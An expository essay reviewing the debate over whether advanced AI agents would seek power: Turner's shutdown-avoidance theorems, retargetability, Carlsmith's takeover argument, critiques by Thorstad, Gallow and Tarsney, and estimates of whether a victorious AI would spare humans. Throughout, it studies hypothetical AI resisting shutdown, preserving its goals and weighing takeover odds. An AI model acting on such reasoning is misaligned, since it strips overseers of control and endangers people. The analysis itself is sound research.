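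That probability depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the model has nine working states and nine shutdown states, perhaps one for each room the robot could be off in, the chance that shutdown is optimal rises from a tenth to a half. Treating shutdown as a single state makes sense if a machine that is off can do nothing further, but an agent's goal might depend heavily on what the rest of the world is like after it stops. For example, a machine whose goal was a safe hospital could have strong reasons to accept shutdown in some situations and not others.

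### What the theorems leave as conjecture

Turner and colleagues proved that, in a finite MDP with the required symmetries, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. They extrapolate from this that an agent maximising its average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it physically could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

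The gap matters because an agent can avoid the shutdown state in more than one way. It could overpower the person at the switch or work so well that nobody wants to switch it off, and Corollary 6.14 applies equally to both. An agent that nobody can switch off is outside human control, but the theorems do not show that it would use up the resources people need to live.

Seeking POWER isn't always optimal either. In one small environment from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because for them the state with more POWER is a detour. POWER is an average, so large gains on a minority of goals can raise it even when the other action is better for most goals.

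Turner (2022) drew bolder conclusions in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He took the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most agent goals conflict with human ones. He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. The theorems support the claim that the agent would resist shutdown, but they don't prove that most goals conflict with human ones.

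Turner also argued that alignment must come first. Humanity built cars before seatbelts, and people died because of the delay, but the world didn't end. He wrote that nobody can learn by trial and error when the risk is extinction, so researchers must solve alignment before they train AI agents smart enough to transform the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent unless the field changes course, though he said he doesn't lay out the full case for that figure in the thesis. He also proposed a training method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks, in the hope that it will then have little effect on the world beyond its assigned task.

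### Agents that are not optimal

No real AI system follows an optimal policy in an environment as complicated as the world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore replaced the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. An agent is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

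The paper explains the idea with a simplified Pac-Man who can end up killed by the ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and Pac-Man goes for the best one.

| Value of the ghost | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Pac-Man's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
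| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

For each setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost, two others keep him alive, because the ghost's value of 10 could go to the cherry or the apple instead. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general rule. If every setting that leads to one set of outcomes has n valid variants that lead to a second set, and no two of these variants coincide, then in each orbit at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. This strengthens the earlier theorems, which guaranteed only that at least as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

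The result doesn't require the agent to choose the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli show that any decision rule that depends only on expected utility is retargetable. This includes satisficing, the "good enough" rule that could still allow seizure of the valley in the stamp example. Suppose Pac-Man accepts any outcome worth at least 5 and picks at random among those. In two of the six rows the ghost is worth 0, so he always survives. In the other four, the ghost is one of two acceptable outcomes, so he dies half the time. Overall he dies in a third of cases, as often as when he maximises.

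Some decision-makers aren't retargetable, such as a Pac-Man that walks into the ghost whatever the values are. Lack of skill can have the same effect, as Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any screen would leave the room under most reward functions. But DQN, an early program that learned Atari games by trial and error, explores too poorly to find the way out, so it stays in the first room however much the items in other rooms are worth. A better explorer might stay when the key in the first room is worth more than a sword outside, and leave to get the sword when the two values are swapped.

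Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently good ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. If they are right, the danger will be hard to avoid, because developers want to build systems they can direct to many different tasks.

The argument still has to connect outcomes to behaviour. Someone driving to a random destination has to keep the car on the road, while someone turning the steering wheel at random does not. The result about power therefore applies to systems that can be redirected from one final outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli accept that systems are less worrying, but also less useful, if only their individual actions can be redirected. They add that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals, because rewards change the agent during training without necessarily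 becoming what it pursues.

### Agents that learn a goal in training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar tried to account for training in the mathematics. They start from the fact that an agent's behaviour in training is usually consistent with several goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the end.

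Krakovna and Kramar call the set of reward functions that fit an agent's training behaviour the *training-compatible goal set*. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random. They place it in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and where it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards always produces another goal in the set.

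The proof uses the fact that the agent visits the shutdown state only once, while it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. Suppose the agent can reach a workshop at the third step and stay there. If the first step's reward counts in full and γ = 0.9, the workshop's reward counts 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 times. If the agent's goal gives shutdown a reward of 1 and the workshop a reward of 0.1, shutting down immediately is worth 1 and the workshop is worth 0.81, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.1 and the workshop is worth 8.1, so the agent goes to the workshop.

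If there are n places like the workshop, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for a share n/(n + 1) of the goals it could have learned. With four such places, the share is 80 per cent. It can grow as γ approaches 1, because the agent then has time to benefit from places further away.

This is a useful answer to the complaint that the earlier theorems ignore training, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. In the eight-state example the agent received the shutdown state's reward forever, whereas here it receives it only once, which makes shutdown less attractive from the start. No state has a negative reward, so the agent never has a reason to stop. The complete break between training and the new situation is also extreme, since most situations a deployed system meets have something in common with its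 training. Krakovna and Kramar list these simplifications and ask for work that relaxes them. The most important is the random choice of goal, because real training may favour some compatible goals heavily over others. The section *Whether trained systems have goals drawn at random* covers the evidence on this.

### Are optimal policies the right thing to study?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo told Turner in an online exchange that thinking about optimal policies was a mistake. His example was a human trying to have as many descendants as possible. A person following the optimal policy for that goal would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what actual people do. Ngo also argued that finding an optimal policy in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power, and that the policy would be more like a cheat sheet with an answer for every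 situation than like skill.

Turner replied that scientists often start with a simplified case, as when physicists treat a cow as a sphere, and then ask which real differences matter. Optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. He also thought that assuming optimality could rule out some actions. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if even people can see that most goals are better served by staying switched on, a superintelligent agent should see it too.

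Ngo replied that some simplified models worsen people's understanding of the real thing. The goals that agents learn might also differ greatly from the space of reward functions in the theorems. Neural networks might, for instance, easily learn to follow rules and only rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without ever wanting survival or resources.

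Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had been "a serious error" that made Turner's own work much less influential. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal goal and an internal model of the world, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. The proofs still hold, but anyone who uses them to predict what an AI will do needs separate evidence that training has produced a planner with goals of that kind.

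In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and his co-authors do argue that AI systems might seek power, because many goals encourage it and training would reinforce such goals. They base this on how training might shape an AI's goals and behaviour, without assuming that its policy is optimal.

### A version without reward functions

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, has a different complaint about the existing theorems. They assume that the agent adds up rewards over time, and they make detailed assumptions about the choices it faces, so they can't establish something meant to hold for a wide range of goals and situations. (Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues that they do little to support fears of catastrophe; see *Whether seeking power amounts to removing humans from control*.)

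In Tarsney's own model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its goal can rank the outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about the goal, he draws it at random from a distribution that favours no outcome and rules out no goal. The agent still maximises expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption about how it pursues its goals.

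Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may be of little use for prediction. In many situations, nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are eleven possible outcomes, and shutdown is one of them. A cautious action lets the agent pick freely among three of the other outcomes. With a risky action, a coin toss decides whether the agent shuts down or picks freely among all ten outcomes other than shutdown. If the agent wants exactly one of the eleven outcomes and doesn't care about the rest, the risky action is better for eight of the eleven possible goals. If it would be equally happy with any outcome but one, the risky action is never better, and it is worse when the unwanted outcome is shutdown. Agents that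 want very specific outcomes therefore tend to gamble for more options, but easily satisfied agents have no reason to, so neither action is more powerful for every goal.

This difficulty shrinks as the amount of power the agent could gain increases. An option that let the agent bring about any outcome it liked would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be better at predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He leaves open how strong the whole argument for catastrophe is, partly because it isn't yet clear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI systems.

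## Whether seeking power amounts to removing humans from control

In the theorems, power is an agent's ability to do well on many different goals. An agent can gain this kind of power without reducing anyone else's, as a student does by learning a second language. An argument that power-seeking AI would lead to catastrophe therefore has to explain why an AI's gain in power would reduce humanity's.

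### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith set out one such explanation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. His argument is that, by 2070:

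1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
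6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave each a rough probability and put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent, an estimate he called highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, so someone could accept his reasoning in full and still expect things to turn out well.

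In Carlsmith's account, an AI in conflict with humans gains power at their expense. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An agent with a goal that people object to would be trying to overcome their opposition, so the power it needs would include power over them.

### From finding power useful to taking it at any price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims of very different strength:

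- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as money or power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

In one sentence, Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from Goal Realization, the claim that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, to Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

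Another philosopher, Gallow, adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that pursuing power can be irrational even for someone with no scruples. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the delivery.

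Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim still. Most people want to be paid every month, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks people don't try to rule the world partly because they fear failing, but also because most of them find the idea unappealing.

The bank example is limited because Thorstad has scruples and an AI might not. He accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but says the degree matters. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires one of two much larger errors. The AI might give human disempowerment far too little weight, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss, which he calls *rapid swamping*. For example, an AI that counted human disempowerment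 as a loss of 1,000 points and each stamp as a gain of one would disempower humanity for 1,001 extra stamps, even though it cares about people.

Thorstad finds no good argument that developers will build systems with errors this large, partly because language models already understand moral reasons well. The section *Whether trained systems have goals drawn at random* covers that evidence.

### What avoiding shutdown leaves open

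Thorstad's first objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that they support the wrong premise in an argument that AI will cause catastrophe, a fault he calls *premise shifting*. The theorems suggest that an agent would avoid being switched off. This counters the claim that people could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the AI would try to take over.

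Turner and colleagues fill the gap with their conjecture about agents gathering resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers two ways to support it. The first is that an agent could keep more options open by taking resources and stopping people from interfering. But an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and Gallow suggests that people may themselves be a source of options. The second is that agents seek power by definition, because having power just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, but an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power in that sense.

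Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove, but avoiding shutdown and taking control are more closely connected than he suggests. If people want to switch a machine off and it reliably prevents them, they have already lost control over one decision. How much more they lose depends on whether it prevents them by, for example, hiding a copy of itself or disabling every government that could order a search. The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many cases of it could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

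### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that developers might easily remove the threat the theorems describe. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep.

By the earlier calculation, a patient agent that could settle in any of 1,000 ordinary states or in one shutdown state has about a 0.1 per cent chance of preferring shutdown. If 9,000 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, the chance that the agent's best state is in Dreamland is 9,000/10,000, or 90 per cent. The agent is then harmless for most goals, although nothing outside Dreamland has changed.

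| How the harmless states count | How the ordinary states count | Chance that a harmless state is best |
|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state | 1,000 separate states | 0.1% |
| 9,000 separate Dreamland states | 1,000 separate states | 90% |
| Dreamland as a single state | 1,000 separate states | 0.1% |
| Dreamland as a single state | 4 groups of similar states | 20% |

Thorstad says this leaves defenders of the theorems with two choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could avert the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike, in which case the number of states is no longer evidence of what the agent will do.

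Dreamland would be a poor safeguard in practice. An agent that went straight there would do no useful work, so developers would have a reason to remove the option. A real machine in Dreamland would also still run on a computer that somebody could unplug, and it might try to protect that computer. And because a tenth of goals would not lead an agent to Dreamland, ten agents with independently drawn goals would all go there only about 35 per cent of the time.

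But a way of counting is flawed if it implies that a machine becomes safe once it has enough sheep to count, whether or not the example would work as engineering.

Defenders do better to say that the agent would treat the Dreamland states alike, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this response. But they then have to apply the same test to the ordinary states. If the agent cares only about which of four broad groups of ordinary states it ends up in, and its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four or Dreamland, the chance that it prefers Dreamland is one in five. Defenders can reply that the outside world offers more differences worth caring about than the inside of an idle machine. AI systems that play chess, collect stamps or research cancer would each prefer something in the outside world to Dreamland. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what AI systems will care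 about, which the theorems can't establish.

### Could the agent easily have had another goal?

An agent acts on the goal it has, not on the shuffled versions that the theorems count. Thorstad calls this the *motivational inertness* of the shuffles. In the eight-state example, an agent shuts itself down if it values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and the other three states at 0. Seven out of eight shuffles give the 3 to another state, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those goals.

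Thorstad compares this to shuffling his own values. Suppose he rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber. He doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more of the possible shuffles would rank a crime highest, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one.

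In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad makes the related point that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an AI, so they describe what might happen if those people used no judgement. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but says that this needs an argument. He also objects that the agents in the models are wise enough to overthrow humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. Soares's distinction between understanding a value and acting on it is a fair answer to that objection, but it doesn't answer the point about shuffles, which depends on what training does to an AI's goals.

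### What follows if the goals really are random

Gallow grants the claim that Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. He gives each possible world a number for how much Sia wants it. Before sampling, every world has the same expected number, and each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. How much she wants one world is independent of how much she wants another.

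His standard for convergence is low. If Sia has n options, an option counts as convergent if she picks it with a probability above 1/n. In a single decision between two options, neither has an advantage, because random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds three biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose she can open one of two doors, each with a known outcome behind it, or spin a wheel that gives one of four other outcomes with equal probability. The wheel's value to her is the average of four random numbers, which is rarely very high. If the values of all six outcomes come from the same bell curve, she has about a 36 per cent chance of opening each door and about a 28 per cent chance of spinning the wheel.

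She also tends to choose actions that give her more options later. If she can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, she takes today's only if it is her favourite of the ten, so she waits with 90 per cent probability.

Finally, in many decisions she tends to keep her desires as they are. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between tea and coffee, or change them in a way that will make her choose tea. She may care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: unchanged with tea, unchanged with coffee, and changed with tea. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. (Even this is in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

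Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes keeping one's goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. For instance, Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, may not know what she will choose once she is smarter, so enhancing her own mind could leave more to chance.

A preference for having more choices also doesn't imply a preference for staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many start with pulling the trigger, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will very probably pull the trigger.

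Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Getting rid of humanity might leave a lot to chance, because nobody can be sure how people would respond. A world without people might also give Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. And an outcome can be more likely than its alternatives but still unlikely. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

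Gallow's result depends on treating Sia's desires for different worlds as unrelated, but real goals have patterns. An agent that wants stamps slightly prefers a world with a million and one stamps to a world with a million, which is why resources are useful to it. Gallow's method spreads probability over a vast number of desires with no such pattern, so it may hide a bias towards resources that patterned goals would show. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow replied that anyone who objects to his distribution should say which one to use. That is a fair demand, and it applies to both sides, since some patterned goals favour gathering resources without limit and others favour leaving people alone.

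### Measuring power without knowing the goal

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most agents would seek power. He measures an agent's power in a situation by its set of available *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. He compares two situations in four ways and asks how reliably an agent with a randomly drawn goal would choose the situation with more power.

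| When situation A gives more power than situation B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Chooses A more often than B |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A would offer all of B's lotteries and more if some outcomes swapped places | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| A would extend B's range in every direction if some outcomes swapped places | Chooses A more often than B |

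More money can help an agent bring about whichever outcome it prefers. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With a small budget, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 50 per cent, leaving the others at 25 per cent each. With a large budget, it can raise that probability to 70 per cent, leaving the others at 15 per cent each. Unless the agent likes all three outcomes equally, the large budget is better for it.

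The agent would risk failure to get the large budget. If it wants exactly one of the outcomes and gets nothing from a failed attempt, it will try as long as the chance of failure is below about 29 per cent, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If it would be happy with either of two outcomes, it will try only if that chance is below about 12 per cent.

Tarsney takes his results as some support for the claims that survival, information and resources are convergent goals, which seems to contradict Gallow. They differ mainly in what they assume an agent can care about. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes. If it survives, it can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so surviving usually doesn't reduce its options. Gallow's Sia may also care about how an outcome comes about, so she can distinguish between living but doing nothing and dying. Tarsney's assumption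 seems more accurate for an AI trained to complete tasks, although training could also make an AI dislike certain methods.

His measures leave many pairs of situations unranked. He proves that no measure can rank every pair and still predict which situation a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of influence. With ten outcomes, for example, the agent in one situation can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other situation, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 25 per cent, leaving the other nine with one-twelfth each.

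If the agent likes only one outcome, making that outcome more likely gives it a 25 per cent chance of success, while ruling out a different one gives it 11 per cent. If it dislikes only one outcome, ruling that one out guarantees success, while making another more likely gives it a 92 per cent chance. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the better choice depends on whether the agent is hard or easy to please.

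The exception is near-absolute power, which is useful for any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

An agent can gain power, even absolute power, without taking any away from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. If they want different toppings and won't give way, one person's gain in power comes at least partly at the others' expense. Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others.

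Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney agree that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, and none of them claims to have shown that AI systems will be safe. They agree that the abstract arguments don't show that catastrophe is likely. Predicting the outcome would require information about the goals AI systems will actually have and the situations they will face. Tarsney, the least dismissive of the three, points out that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

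Defenders' best reply is that a superintelligence might have only its scruples to hold it back. Scruples aside, people avoid robbing banks mostly because of the effort and the risk of getting caught, and a superintelligence might face little of either. Gallow objects that what deters an agent depends on what it wants, so we can't assume that deterrents weaken as intelligence rises. He is right about effort, which an agent might dislike for its own sake. But the chance of failure also depends on ability, and nearly any agent has a reason to care about failing.

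The chance of success an AI would need before attempting a takeover depends on what it would get without one. Suppose a successful takeover would give it everything it wants, and a failed one would give it nothing. If it could get 90 per cent of what it wants while people stay in control, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it could get only 20 per cent, a chance just above 20 per cent would be enough. Carlsmith accepts much of this in a later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He writes that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI's decision becomes a much harder trade-off.

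Defenders can also say that Thorstad demands more than the argument needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about what a wide range of agents would probably do, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power. If 100 systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of trying to take control, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 per cent. That figure is too high if many of the systems are copies of one model, because copies would tend to behave alike. And an attempt by one system could fail if people and the other 99 systems resisted it.

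## Whether a powerful agent would leave humans a small share

An agent that had taken control from people might not wipe them out. It might care about them a little, need very little to reach its goal, have values close to human ones, or still depend on human work.

### A trace of concern

The Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million metres, 150 billion metres away. Its share of the light is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 billion metres:

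πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An agent that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction.

In his reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people is probably delay, since an agent that kept the Earth habitable would have to build its industry more slowly. Christiano guessed that the delay would be about a month, which is one part in 120 billion of the time available to an agent with ten billion years ahead of it.

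A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and they could easily include slight concern for the civilisation that built it.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers people who think a superintelligence would spare the Earth just because it would lose so little by doing so. The Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77 of the $170 billion that he says the businessman Bernard Arnault owns. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he still won't spend it on something he doesn't want. This argument is right, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who thinks the AI might want people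 to survive. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he did want.

Even an agent that wanted people to survive might not give up the resources this required, because "slight concern" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent sets aside a fixed share of whatever it has for people. If that share were a millionth and people needed only a billionth, they would get a thousand times what they needed. It could also mean that the agent places a fixed value on human survival. If survival were worth 1 point to it and each galaxy were worth 100, it would not give up a galaxy to save the Earth, even if it had a billion others. Having more resources would make this agent more willing to save people only if each extra galaxy mattered less to it the more it had.

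An AI that places a fixed value on people's survival may still spare them if that value is large. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would spare eight billion people unless doing so meant giving up more than eight million stars. The commenter thought this sort of preference had only about a 1 per cent chance of arising in training.

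Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doubts that actual humans would benefit. People who preserve a wild habitat might also try to end the suffering of the animals in it, or adjust the place to suit their own taste. An AI that preserved humanity in this way might end up with an imitation of it. Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes asking the creatures you are helping, and trying something else if they hate what you are doing. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

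An agent that is concerned about humans has a reason to listen to their objections if it cares what they want, but not if it merely likes having them around.

Christiano also suggests reasons for an agent to treat people well even if it doesn't care about them. An agent that seems to have won can't rule out being in a simulation whose builder will reward it for treating people well. If kindness takes a billionth of its resources and the reward would double them, a one-in-a-billion chance of the reward is enough to make up for the loss. Soares finds such arguments implausible. The same reasoning could also favor killing people, because an equally small chance of a reward for that would count just as much.

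Slight concern for humans may not be enough to save them if several AIs are fighting each other. A secure ruler would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but the same delay could make one side lose a war. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A weaker AI might also kill many people during the takeover itself, because it has no other reliable way to win.

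Redwood Research gives rough estimates that assume misaligned AIs have already taken over. It gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation is not enough. After allowing for the chance that the AIs care more strongly about people, it estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. The takeover itself adds about 5 percentage points, and AIs that actively want people dead add about 4. The total chance of extinction is roughly 25 per cent, with about half of all people expected to die. Levin, writing on LessWrong, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so industrial expansion is unlikely to kill them merely as a side effect.

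These are guesses about minds that nobody has seen. If the agent cared slightly about humans, that would weaken the argument that they would go extinct. It would also weaken the argument that the agent's plan would leave no room for them, since the plan would set something aside for people. It would do little to weaken the argument that humans would lose power, because people on a spared Earth could live only as the agent allowed.

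### Goals of limited ambition

An agent might also leave people alone because its goal doesn't require controlling everything. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, notes that an agent's goal may be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future.

The usual reply is that extra resources still make success more certain. To test this, suppose an AI's only goal is to get one box of vaccine to a village. Each lorry it sends has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the others, and one arrival is enough.

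| Lorries sent | Chance of success | Percentage points added by the last lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 |

The reply is correct if the AI's only goal is to maximise its chance of success. Each extra lorry helps a little, though less than the one before, so the AI never has enough. An AI that needs only a 99 per cent chance can stop at two lorries. An AI that maximises its chance of success minus one percentage point per lorry can also stop at two, because the third adds only 0.9 points.

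The AI with the 99 per cent target can stop at two lorries, but it has no reason to prefer that to seizing every lorry in the country, which also meets the target. Turner and Tadepalli's result on satisficers covers agents that are indifferent in this way. The target needs to be combined with a preference for using fewer resources.

People can also put an agent's goal at risk, and a small goal protects them only if the agent can tolerate that risk. If there is a 5 per cent chance that people turn all the lorries back, two lorries succeed about 94 per cent of the time, and no number of lorries gets above 95 per cent. An AI with a 90 per cent target can accept this, but one with a 99 per cent target must either fail or take away people's ability to interfere. The AI that counts lorries as losses would also overpower people if that took no more than four lorries' worth of effort, since it would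 gain almost five percentage points.

Yudkowsky adds that limited ambition may not last. The easiest plan for a lazy agent might be to build a helper that isn't lazy, since a maximiser would easily meet a 99 per cent target. To rule this out, the agent's dislike of using resources has to extend to the resources its helpers use. An aversion to side effects, like the one Turner proposed training into agents, could do this if it counted everything that follows from the agent's actions. But vaccinating a village changes it in countless ways, and someone has to decide which changes count as side effects.

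He also doubts that training would produce limited goals. A goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a goal with a hundred parts, probably at least one of them can always use more energy. If each part independently had a 5 per cent chance of being unlimited in this way, the chance that at least one was unlimited would be over 99 per cent. If the chance for each part were 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one would be under 10 per cent. Christiano uses much the same reasoning to expect that one of an AI's many preferences will be kind, so anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's version should take Christiano's seriously.

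Yudkowsky and Grace also disagree about developers' incentives. Yudkowsky says that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that an easygoing AI is not the most profitable kind, and if one company stopped there, others would go further. Grace answers that buyers don't want a maximiser that causes damage while pursuing its goal, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She describes systems that reliably push towards a goal without searching for new ways to achieve it, such as a household robot that tidies up by following very many simple rules.

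Grace's point is a good reason to expect many limited systems. But buyers don't pay for all the damage their systems do to others, and she accepts that they will therefore choose more goal-directed systems than would be best for society. And Yudkowsky's argument requires only one unlimited system, provided it is strong enough to overcome the rest.

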